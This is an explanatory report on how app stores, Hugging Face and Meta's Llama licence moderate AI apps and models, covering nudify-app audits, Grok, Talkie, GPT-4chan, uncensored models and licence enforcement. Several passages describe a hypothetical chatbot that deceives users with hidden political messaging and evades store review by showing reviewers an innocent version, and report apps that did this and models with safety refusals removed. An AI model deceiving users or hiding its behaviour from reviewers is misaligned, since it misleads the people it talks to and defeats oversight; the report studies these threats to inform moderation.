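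For the third audit, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the project set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The researchers also tried ordinary phrases such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and downloaded the first 15 results for each. The boy's accounts could get 135 apps that undressed people, with or without parental controls.

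| Audit in 2026 | Search terms | Apps able to undress people | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | "Nudify" and "undress", plus CNBC's list | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | "Nudify", "undress", "deepfake" and the stores' own suggestions | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 14 terms, some of them innocuous | 135 across both | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

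*Results of the Tech Transparency Project's audits. Downloads and revenue are the analytics firm AppMagic's figures.*

### What 705 million downloads can mean

The download totals cover each app's whole life and every reason for installing it, including harmless ones such as putting a friend's face on a film poster. A person who installed five of the apps may be counted five times. The totals therefore don't show how many people used the apps to undress someone, or how many such pictures they made.

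Judging by the individual apps, most downloads seem to have had little to do with nudity. Bodiva, whose "Show Off Body" template undressed a test figure with a tap, had just over 10,000 downloads. AI Dress Up, which let users try on outfits but would also produce nudes, had more than 10 million. The October total is nearly eight times January's, probably because a search for "AI photo editor" returns some of the world's most popular apps.

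The three totals also don't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because each audit used different searches and so counted a different set of apps. When a store removes an app, its past downloads also drop out of the next total. April's set had fewer downloads than January's but more revenue. A useful measure would track the same apps' downloads, or their users' activity, before and after removal, but the project did not publish one.

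The revenue figures are better evidence of the stores' interests. Apple and Google take up to 30 per cent of what users pay inside apps, so they may have earned as much as $35 million from the January set, though some of that came from harmless features. Courts have often protected app stores under Section 230, an American law that generally frees websites from liability for what others post. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* explains that David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, is trying to get round this by basing his legal argument on the stores' cut of payments. In July Apple removed several more apps after legal action accusing it of letting such tools stay, as Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

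### Apple's private threat to Grok

Early in January 2026, people on X were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures were of children. In a letter that Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google* dates to 9 January, three Democratic senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok from their stores, but neither company did.

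Apple was negotiating in private, according to a letter it sent the senators on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. It had found that both X and Grok broke its rules and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected the first update because its "changes didn't go far enough", according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok after further changes.

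During those weeks, xAI announced several restrictions. It limited image editing to paying subscribers, made it harder to edit pictures of real people, and blocked some image generation in certain countries. Apple's pressure probably explains part of this, but it is unclear how much, because regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations at the same time. NBC found that users could still get past some of the limits by rewording their requests.

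### Why the threat worked and the reviews didn't

Apple didn't have to look for Grok's violation because X users had posted the results in public, and reporters and senators were describing them daily. xAI also had a lot to lose from removal and could not come back under another name. Apple could hold up xAI's updates until it complied, and xAI had the engineers to do so.

The same pressure worked on some much smaller developers once somebody identified their apps. Bizo Mobile, the Polish company behind AI Dress Up, told the Tech Transparency Project "You are right" and released a stricter Android version the same day. Facetrix removed or restricted its lingerie templates. So a developer's size may matter less than it seems. The stores could make developers change their apps or lose their listings, but they had trouble finding the apps that needed changing.

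Apple and Google had been slow to notice such apps before. In an earlier case, Apple removed three only after 404 Media sent it links. Some of these apps look harmless in the store and advertise their real use elsewhere. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* begins with one such advertisement on Reddit. Both stores also base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps. Still, the project's researchers found DreamFace's fault with one picture and a two-sentence prompt, and a paid reviewer could have done the same.

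The senators complained of favouritism. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the companies' patience towards xAI with their quick removal of apps for reporting immigration raids after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Apple had also given Parler only 24 hours to produce a moderation plan in 2021, whereas Grok stayed in the store while Apple considered it in breach of its rules. The operator of a famous product could hope for the same leniency, but our four with their history tutor could not expect it.

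### Talkie, and the rules for chatbots

In late November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a chatbot app from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, from its App Store. Talkie lets people talk to invented characters, often romantically, and had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website, according to *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Parents in Australia and the United States had found sexual and abusive conversations between the characters and their children. Apple removed the app after reporters asked it for comment, and it gave sexual content as its reason, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The app was still on Google Play on 24 November, with more than 50 million downloads.

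Neither store appears to have removed a chatbot for political manipulation or extremism. Apple accepted Gab AI in 2026, and Parler lost its place over what its users posted. The closest case is Talkie, which its makers designed to hold people's attention. Users of Talkie and its Chinese version spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them. But Apple would have had a much weaker reason to act if Talkie's characters had used that time to politely recommend a political movement.

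Apple's rules would give it a few grounds for removing the history tutor. The guidelines make developers responsible for any chatbot they offer and require a way to filter objectionable material, report it and block abusive users. They ban "false information", though the examples are things like fake location trackers. The ban on hidden features fits the tutor best, because an app's purpose must be clear to its users and to Apple. The tutor also could not collect donations inside the app unless its operators were an approved nonprofit. But Apple also says it supports "all points of view" in the store as long as apps are respectful to people who disagree.

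Apple tightened its App Store rules on 16 October 2026. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares the new text with Apple's announcement. The rules now list AI apps that create content among those that need filters and a complaints system, and a separate rule, 2.5.19, bars apps that behave one way in review and another afterwards. Both changes were aimed at nudification, and Google's August statement is also about sexual images.

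The required safeguards also depend on the developer being honest. Apple took them from its rules for social networks, where the company running the app is supposed to protect people from other users. With a malicious chatbot, the operator does the harm and would receive the complaints. Users can complain to Apple instead, but only if they realise something is wrong.

### Testing a chatbot that behaves itself

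An undressing app fails the test as soon as it produces the picture, and a reviewer can see this without making a political judgment. The tutor may answer hundreds of questions properly before one touches on its movement. If it put its message into one conversation in fifty, a reviewer would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing the message in ten ordinary conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and would need about 150 for a 95 per cent chance. Even then, the reviewer might take it for an ordinary mistake, since all chatbots make some. A reviewer who already suspected the movement could ask about it directly and might need only one conversation.

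The operator can also change the chatbot after Apple's review. Its instructions usually sit on the operator's server, so he can rewrite them without submitting anything to Apple. This breaks Apple's rules, but the rules don't help a reviewer see the change.

WIRED reported in November on a network of more than 400 connected undressing apps and web domains, which posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-portrait makers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), each app, once installed, sent a server a unique identifier, the user's language and where the user had come from. The server then instructed the app to show either the innocent version or the explicit one. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, thought that arriving through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram was one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opened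 the app directly would see the innocent one. Apple removed 19 apps. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the researchers had traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company.

The tutor's operators could easily copy this. The server could give neutral history lessons to everyone who found the app by searching the store, and slanted ones only to people who had clicked an advertisement in a sympathetic Facebook group. Bouchaud could recognise the hidden version as soon as he reached it, but someone investigating the tutor would have to know that there were two versions and compare their answers to the same questions.

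Google's approach is more likely to work than a single inspection. It retests AI apps after approval, and it will act against an app advertised on any platform as able to undress people, even if the app can't do it. A similar rule for chatbots would catch an operator who promoted the tutor to the movement's supporters as a way to convert their friends. Testers could also use accounts like the imaginary 13-year-old's to talk to a suspicious chatbot for several weeks. This would cost far more than testing a photo editor, but it is not technically difficult.

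The recruiter who poses as a counsellor is easier to catch than the tutor because his chatbot leaves conversations on a teenager's phone, which is how parents found out about Talkie. But by then the app is installed, and removing it from the store doesn't delete it from the phone. In the October audit, nudify apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores.

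Removal would deprive the operator of new users. When Google removes an app for sexual images, it also bars the app from advertising or earning money on any Google platform. If Google did the same to a deceptive chatbot, losing advertising might hurt the operator more than losing the listing, because the operator could replace the app with a web page but would still have to get people to visit it.

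## Hugging Face, 2022 to 2026: removing models that others have copied

After Apple removes a chatbot app, the copies on people's phones still depend on the operator's server. But anyone who has downloaded a language model from Hugging Face, the largest model hub, can keep using it without the company, which can delete only its own copy. Hugging Face faced this problem in June 2022, when it had hardly any rules about models and someone uploaded one that imitated 4chan.

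### A model trained on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, took the open-weight model GPT-J and trained it further on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He named the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours and more than 30,000 over a few days. Users were confused at first but soon recognized the bots by how often they posted.

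On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the experiment, which he later called a prank. He also put the model on Hugging Face, with a demonstration that visitors could try in a browser. The bots had already finished posting by then, and he told critics that the site only stored the model. Hugging Face could still decide how easily other people could get the model and repeat the experiment.

The argument took place on the model's Hugging Face page. In a discussion titled *Decision to Post*, a user named KCramer could see why someone might build and test such a model, but not why Kilcher had let it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wanted the site to release the model only to people who registered and described their research, as medical archives do with patient data. Kilcher asked her to name one harm that people could not already cause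 with GPT-J or a list of swear words.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the company had decided to keep the model, as long as its page carried warnings and the browser demonstration was off. He thought it would let people compare a model trained on such text with others, and would help researchers study a site whose posts were already in some large models' training data. He also mentioned that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-J on a test of truthfulness. That point was weak because, as The Gradient explained, all these models did worse than random guessing on the test's multiple-choice questions, so a slightly better score probably meant that GPT-4chan's answers were more random.

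Hugging Face then quickly released a feature for restricting access to a model, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards blocked the model altogether. An employee wrote that the company had found no licence or access control that would limit it to researchers. By that time people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. One user wrote in the same discussion that he had copied all the files to other sites, and others posted links on Twitter and Reddit.

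There is no public count of how many people used those copies. Anyone who wanted to repeat the prank still needed posting software, which Kilcher had not released, and a way past the defences of 4chan, which had blocked him. Those defences may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than the loss of the Hugging Face page.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a moderator can't assess a complaint about a model by reading it, as they would a post, partly because a model contains material nobody can see by looking at the file. GPT-J can reproduce at least 1 per cent of its training text, and a model can also combine facts from many sources into a statement that appeared in none of them. A hub may learn of such content only after people have begun using the model.

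A hub has to decide which uses of a model justify removing it. It could base that decision on the uploader's intended purpose, on actual misuse, or on possible misuse. The intended purpose is the easiest to judge, because the title and description often reveal it. Actual misuse happens off the hub, so someone has to bring the hub evidence of it. A rule against possible misuse would cover almost any capable language model.

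GPT-4chan was easy to judge by its intended purpose, since Kilcher himself called it "the most horrible model on the internet". The history tutor would be nearly impossible to catch that way because it would have no page on Hugging Face to remove. Its four operators would download a general model that thousands of other people use and write their instructions about the movement on their own computer.

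In its August 2022 policy, Hugging Face gave guidelines for comments but asked users to discuss what the rules for models should be. In June 2023 it adopted a single list of rules for everything on the site, which bans hate speech, scams, disinformation and "intentionally deceptive" content. By May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders also had to take steps to reduce the risk that their files would help produce child abuse or pro-terror material.

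Taken literally, that duty would seem to rule out many uncensored models, because their makers deliberately removed a safeguard against such material. But NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Enforcement depends largely on complaints. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, most of them apparently re-uploaded from Civitai. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). A year later most of those accounts still seemed to be there (Transformer, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*). If Hugging Face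 is this slow to act on files with explicit names, it is unlikely to search for text models that might later be used for propaganda.

### 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies

The best recent count of uncensored language models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages, went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, some blends of several models and some sets of harmful training text.

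A repackaged copy is a model that someone, usually not its maker, has compressed or converted and republished. Compression stores each parameter with fewer digits. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The compressed copy answers slightly less well but is just as likely to answer. About 41 per cent of the models and copies in the count have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The small Llama in Hackenburg's experiments had 8 billion.

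Making the models and copying them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61 per cent had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had published copies, but three of them had published 52 per cent of the copies. The largest is partly automated and takes requests from the public.

Makers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the jump to a free program that let people without specialist knowledge alter a model. The program explains most of the jump but probably not all of it, since it accounted for only 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. The other 46 per cent would be roughly 155 a month, still well above the old average. The increase doesn't necessarily make the supply more dangerous, because many of the models are alterations of the same few popular ones and an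 operator will use only one or two.

Applications are a better sign of what people do with the models. The team found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent. GPT-5 classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent could be used for good or bad purposes. Propaganda and recruitment are not among the main categories, unsurprisingly, since the code for a deceptive chatbot looks like the code for any other chatbot.

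New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before the new program came out, and coincided with the growth of another model library, whose software makes models very easy to install. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that library, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The family of models that the propaganda network on X adopted in 2024 runs 30 per cent of the applications, and much of that share is due to how easy the models are to find in the library. Convenience therefore seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

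### How far to trust the counts

One AI model, GPT-5, did all of the sorting in a single pass. Nobody checked a sample by hand, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it did not measure GPT-5's error rate. The 25 per cent figure is the most doubtful, because judging a programmer's intentions from a short description is harder than recognising an uncensored model.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to think the figure is too high. Two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub projects for the study and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They considered only 14 of these (6 per cent) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the study labels "not safe for work", which covers dark themes as well as erotic ones. The two studies defined "malicious" differently and looked at different periods, so the true share could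 lie between their figures or outside that range.

Lin and colleagues also count 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face as of July 2025, more than three times the 3,471 originals in the later study. Most of the difference comes from how the studies define what they count. Lin and colleagues include 8,647 compressed copies (74.5 per cent of their total), without which 2,951 models remain. They also include 744 blends and some unaltered general models, counted because their developers released them without safety training. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary release from the company Mistral. It is fairer to compare their total with the 12,360 items of all kinds that 10a Labs found, which is a similar number.

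Their method was quite different, which makes the agreement more reassuring. They mapped which models were derived from which others and what texts each was trained on, then trained a program to infer from these connections whether a model was uncensored. They tested 84 of the models it picked out, and all were uncensored.

The tests give some idea of what an operator gains from such a model. The team put 55 forbidden requests to the 84 models and to 22 ordinary open ones. The requests came from AI companies' lists of prohibited uses, five per category.

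| Type of request | Uncensored models | Ordinary open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% |
| All 11 categories | 69% | 23% |

*Share of requests that the models answered without a stock phrase of refusal, in the tests by Lin and colleagues.*

Even a rambling answer would count as a success here, but two other AI models also rated the uncensored answers as much more harmful. The political requests were presumably worse than ordinary advocacy. Even closed models rarely refuse ordinary advocacy, so the tutor would gain less from an uncensored model than a fraudster would.

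A chatbot that will say hateful things is also not necessarily persuasive. One application that Lin and colleagues tested, which imitates Hitler and runs on a model with 410 million parameters, answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts. The Qwen model of about that size in Hackenburg's study had no measurable effect on people's opinions.

Of the 11,598 models, 1,916 (16.5 per cent) carried a label saying they were not for all audiences. The label only warns visitors, and the models were still on the site, although Lin and colleagues treat the label as a sign that the site had found a breach of its policy. The team also found 3,826 of the 11,598 models (33 per cent) on at least one of five other hubs, which often import models from Hugging Face to attract users. When the researchers reported their findings, two of the smaller hubs promised to use them to improve their services.

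### What a ban would take down

If Hugging Face decided to act against uncensored models, it could start with the people who make them, as it did with Kilcher. The maker whose work others have copied most had published 192 originals, about 5.5 per cent of the total, and other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of them. If the site banned this maker, those copies would stay up because they belong to other accounts.

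The site could remove far more copies by banning the three largest repackagers, who had published 2,905, 936 and 364. Together they published 4,205 of the 8,164 copies, or 52 per cent.

| Action by Hugging Face | Originals removed | Copies removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the most copied maker | 192 (5.5%) | None of the 1,800 that others made |
| Ban the 22 most productive makers | About 1,080 (31%) | Only those they made themselves |
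| Remove one maker's models and every copy of them | 192 (5.5%) | About 1,800 (22%) |
| Ban the three largest repackagers | Only those they made themselves | 4,205 (52%) |

*Worked from the counts by 10a Labs. The site has not announced any of these measures.*

Even the last of these would leave most of the models available. The originals would remain, and many have copies from several accounts. If repackagers chose models at random, an original with two copies would lose both about 27 per cent of the time (0.515 × 0.515). One with nine copies, the average for the most copied maker, would lose all nine in fewer than one in 300 cases. In practice, repackagers all tend to copy popular models, which protects the ones an operator is most likely to want.

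The gain would probably also shrink over time. The three accounts dominate because they have automated the work and respond to requests, but others could do the same. Their users could ask another repackager or compress the originals themselves. In early 2026, people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models and copies a month. At that pace, new uploads would match the number removed within four or five months. A ban would slow uploads for a while, since the three accounts produced so many of them, but how long would depend on how quickly others took over.

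Banning a repackager's account would also remove many models that aren't uncensored. The third-largest repackager had published more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them were uncensored. Hugging Face would more likely delete the offending files than the account, but it would then have to decide file by file, which a ban was supposed to avoid.

Sometime after 10a Labs finished collecting its data in March, the second-largest repackager's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. It is not clear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. Eleven per cent of the copies in the count vanished at once, which would have taken dozens of bans on smaller accounts. 10a Labs maintains that the models survive as copies elsewhere, which is very likely because the account mostly repackaged other people's work. This was something like a trial of removing models, but it came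 after the data collection, so nobody has measured how many models became harder to find or whether downloads fell.

The third row of the table may be the most practical option. A copy's page usually names the model it came from, and Lin and colleagues used this information to trace thousands of copies. Hugging Face could do the same, and remove a model with all its known descendants. Uploaders would soon leave the information out, as the archivists of Civitai's models did, but their files would then be harder to find.

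Hugging Face would still not know which models operators are using. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and 79 per cent of them used more than one model. One service had renamed two well-known open models so that its customers would not recognise them. If Hugging Face removed the model behind such a website, the operator would still have the file, and probably a second model already running.

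### Demonstrations that the site runs itself

Hugging Face has much more control over its hosted demonstrations, called Spaces, than over models that others have copied. Spaces are web pages where anyone can try a model without installing it, and they run on the company's own computers. If Hugging Face closes a Space, the page stops working at once, so its control is similar to that of a company that runs models for customers.

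It has made little use of that control, at least for images. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular Spaces in June 2026 for *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics. An AI model read the Spaces' source code and found that 3 per cent checked the pictures or videos they produced, while none checked what users asked for. The researchers also gave the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces a photograph of a woman, who was not a real person, with one short request to undress her, and seven complied.

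To find out what visitors wanted, the researchers opened their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which an AI model classed 73 per cent as sexual. Most of those asked to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent involved a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not advertised the pages for sexual purposes. It may not be one, because they recorded no accounts or addresses, to protect users' privacy, and a few people who kept rewording failed requests could have sent a good part of the total.

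The findings reached Congress within two days. In a letter of 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Delangue how many such tools the company had found and removed. According to the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but had reportedly said that filtering requests or results across the whole platform was not technically possible. This claim has some merit, because each Space runs its author's own code. But the few Spaces that did check their pictures mostly used a standard free filter. The company could require one in every popular image Space and close those whose developers refuse.

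No equivalent text filter would catch the tutor, because its answers about history would be polite and a filter for hate speech or explicit content would pass them all. The audit of source code covered only pictures and video, so it is also unknown how many hosted chatbots have any filter. An operator could run the tutor for free on a Space, but the company could close it at any moment and visitors could see from the address that it was a demonstration, so he would do better to move it once he has a following.

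### Should uncensored models be there at all?

Hugging Face and many of its users believe that open access does more good than harm. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company reasons that harms depend on context, so it weighs the tensions in each case and discusses them with its users. It had made a similar argument for keeping GPT-4chan, that researchers need access to bad models to study them.

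Uncensored models have ordinary uses too. Security researchers ask about attacks in order to prevent them, and standard chatbots sometimes refuse to answer. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that the police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. People also complain that the big companies' chatbots refuse harmless questions. At least one company sells access to uncensored models as a lawful service, and it paid a well-known maker of such models to produce one. Other accounts on Hugging Face then published 73 repackaged copies of that model.

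The developer of one program for altering models argued to NPR that AI models are tools, and that a very small group of companies now decides what everyone may ask them. If hubs removed unrestricted models, he said, powerful people would still have them, which would "lock in power structures forever". This is a serious point about surveillance or weapons, where governments and large firms could keep abilities that others lack. It is less convincing about persuasion, because nearly any model will argue for a cause when asked. Ordinary people lose little in politics if a hub takes down the models that also write terrorist propaganda.

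A better reason for caution is that Hugging Face could use its discretion badly. It removed models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, citing a licence that forbade political use, but left up similar models of Joe Biden (404 Media, *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*). Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure lay behind the removal request. A rule broad enough to cover deceptive political chatbots would give every government a formal way to request removals.

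People also use these models for harm. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that NPR cites. On a crime forum, someone who wanted an AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. These are anecdotes, and better evidence is hard to collect because the models run on people's own computers. Hunter worried most about the models' tone. Some altered models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he imagined the effect on a person with no other company, which a recruiter's chatbot would deliberately aim for.

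The two sides disagree mainly about whether inconvenience makes a difference. Kilcher told his critics that anyone could do the same with GPT-J, which was true for a capable programmer. The Gradient answered that he had done the hard early steps for people who could program but knew nothing about AI. The GitHub figures support The Gradient's argument, since new applications multiplied when the models became simple to install. A hub that removed the most convenient uncensored models might therefore discourage many casual users, including some who would have set up a crude hate bot or a scam in an afternoon.

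Removing models would do almost nothing to stop an operator who is prepared to spend a week on the problem. Hugging Face could reduce some of the harm, with little loss to research and satire, by acting first against models whose makers advertise a harmful purpose, as Kilcher did, and against the demonstrations on its own machines. The company would then not have to guess what a general model might do. The program's developer already expects hubs to go further, and told NPR that he is working to keep the program available to the public if they take the altered models down.

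## Llama: enforcing the terms of a model licence

A model's licence sets the terms on which people may use it, so the developer can try to control even the copies that Hugging Face cannot delete. Ordinary software licences mostly concern copying and resale, though *Moderating Model Marketplaces* mentions one from 2002 that required people to use the code "for Good, not Evil". Some AI developers now restrict use in earnest by attaching an acceptable use policy. If an operator breaks the policy, the developer can withdraw permission to use the model, wherever the operator keeps the file.

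### What Meta forbids

Meta's Llama is probably the best-known model with an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, alter and republish the model free of charge if they follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits most of what a malicious persuasive chatbot would do.

| Kind of chatbot | What Meta forbids |
| --- | --- |
| History tutor that hides its cause | Intentionally deceiving others, including by spreading disinformation |
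| Recruiter posing as a human counsellor | Promoting violence or terrorism; passing off the model's output as a person's |
| Bot that torments a chosen victim | Harassing, threatening or bullying people, or helping others to do so |
| Seller of worthless investments | Promoting fraud |
| Network of fake accounts on X | Fake online engagement; passing off the model's output as a person's |

*Rules in the Llama 4 policy that each kind of chatbot would break.*

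Meta's list of prohibited uses does not include hate speech, so a chatbot that praised Hitler without promoting violence or harassing anyone would break the policy mainly by lying. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines disinformation very broadly. The definition includes true information presented in a way that suggests a false conclusion, and the information only has to mislead people, whatever the intention. The history tutor could therefore break the rule without stating a falsehood, by leaving out facts that embarrass its movement. Many campaign leaflets could also meet this definition, so Meta would have to decide which cases to pursue.

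Llama 4's policy also bans removing the model's safety measures, a rule that Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* does not contain. Anyone who makes an uncensored Llama 4 therefore breaks the licence, even if nobody misuses the model. The model's refusals had always helped enforce the policy. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid the same categories of harm that its licence prohibited. Once someone removes those refusals, Meta has only the licence to rely on.

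The licence gives Meta modest remedies. Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaks a term, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. The licence sets no penalty for breach and does not require Meta to act. If someone ignores a termination, Meta has to go to court in California, because the licence gives the courts there exclusive jurisdiction. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same provisions.

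### Models that come without rules

An operator can avoid Llama's restrictions by choosing a model whose licence doesn't forbid any uses. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets people use a program for any purpose and mainly requires those who pass it on to include the licence and credit its makers. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on these terms, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced in August that Meta's new 30-billion-parameter model was also under Apache 2.0. Once compressed, it would take up about 15 gigabytes, so a good laptop could run it. Someone whom Meta had barred from using Llama could switch to Glimmer without breaking Meta's rules.

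Meta released a much larger model in October under a new licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that leave the model free for many developers. The announcement mentions no forbidden uses, though the licence may contain some. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) found several other companies that had released models in the same family on the same day under both permissive and restrictive licences.

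Licences like Llama's cover only a small, though growing, share of the models described as open. Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about 23 per cent use Apache 2.0 and nearly 60 per cent carry no licence. Strictly speaking, a developer who publishes a model without a licence has given nobody permission to use it, but he has also set no rules and seems unlikely to sue.

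### A leak and a Chinese military chatbot

Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan. Torrents share files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent removal requests to sites including Hugging Face and GitHub, and GitHub took down a program that downloaded the files. Meta acknowledged to The Verge that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended how it had released the model.

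The removals made the leaked files somewhat harder to find, but people kept sharing and modifying them. In July Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, and then had little reason to pursue copies of the older, weaker model. Nobody seems to have measured how much the removals slowed the spread.

The second case plainly breached the published policy, which forbids military uses. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for military use. They trained the model, called ChatBIT, on about 100,000 military dialogues to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. Reuters could not establish how capable it was or whether anyone had put it into service.

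A Meta executive told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own. Meta knew the researchers' names and institutions from their published paper, information it would rarely have about a propagandist, but it still had no practical way to make them delete the model.

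Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. A licensor can waive its own rules for anyone, so Meta was free to do this, and its FAQ still invites government agencies to request permission for uses the policy prohibits. The ban on military use therefore stops users Meta disapproves of only if they choose to obey it.

Meta does not appear to have sued anyone for breaking the Llama policy or announced that it has ended anyone's licence. It may have enforced the policy privately, because it can end a licence by email, and a company that received such an email would have good reason to comply quietly. But an operator who looked for examples of enforcement would find very little to worry about.

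### What Meta would have to prove

Meta's legal position depends first on whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright law requires a human author, but software sets the billions of numbers in a model automatically during training, and no engineer chooses any of them. A developer could answer that people selected the training text, designed the model and steered the process, much as a photographer chooses a scene and lets the camera record it. Courts do not seem to have settled the question. Meta grants its licence under its "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama, wording that would still make sense if copyright did not apply.

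If copyright protects weights, Meta has a claim against anyone who copies them without permission, including a stranger who downloaded the 2023 torrent. If it doesn't, Meta has to rely mostly on contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it. Meta's licence treats use of the model as agreement, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, by Gorwa and Veale, explains that courts tend to treat such passive terms as weaker than ones a person must click to accept. Hugging Face lets developers require users to click to accept terms and give contact details before downloading a model. It doesn't check the details, so Gorwa and Veale suspect this may be "friction theatre". An operator who gets a repackaged copy from someone else's page may never see the request.

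Copyright might not be enough to enforce the list of forbidden uses either. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that World of Warcraft players who ran a bot against the game's rules had broken a contract but not infringed copyright, because the rule had nothing to do with copying the game. A judge could easily say the same of someone who uses a lawfully downloaded Llama to deceive people. Meta would then have to show what the breach had cost it, which is difficult when the model is free.

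Only Meta could bring that case. A teenager's parents might sue the recruiter for what he did to their child, but they could not enforce a licence between him and Meta. They could report the violation to Meta and hope that it acted. For some models, it is unclear who the licensor is. In October 2022 Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, saying that its property had been leaked. Runway, the company that uploaded it, replied that it had created the model with university researchers and that Stability AI had only donated computing power. Stability AI dropped the request.

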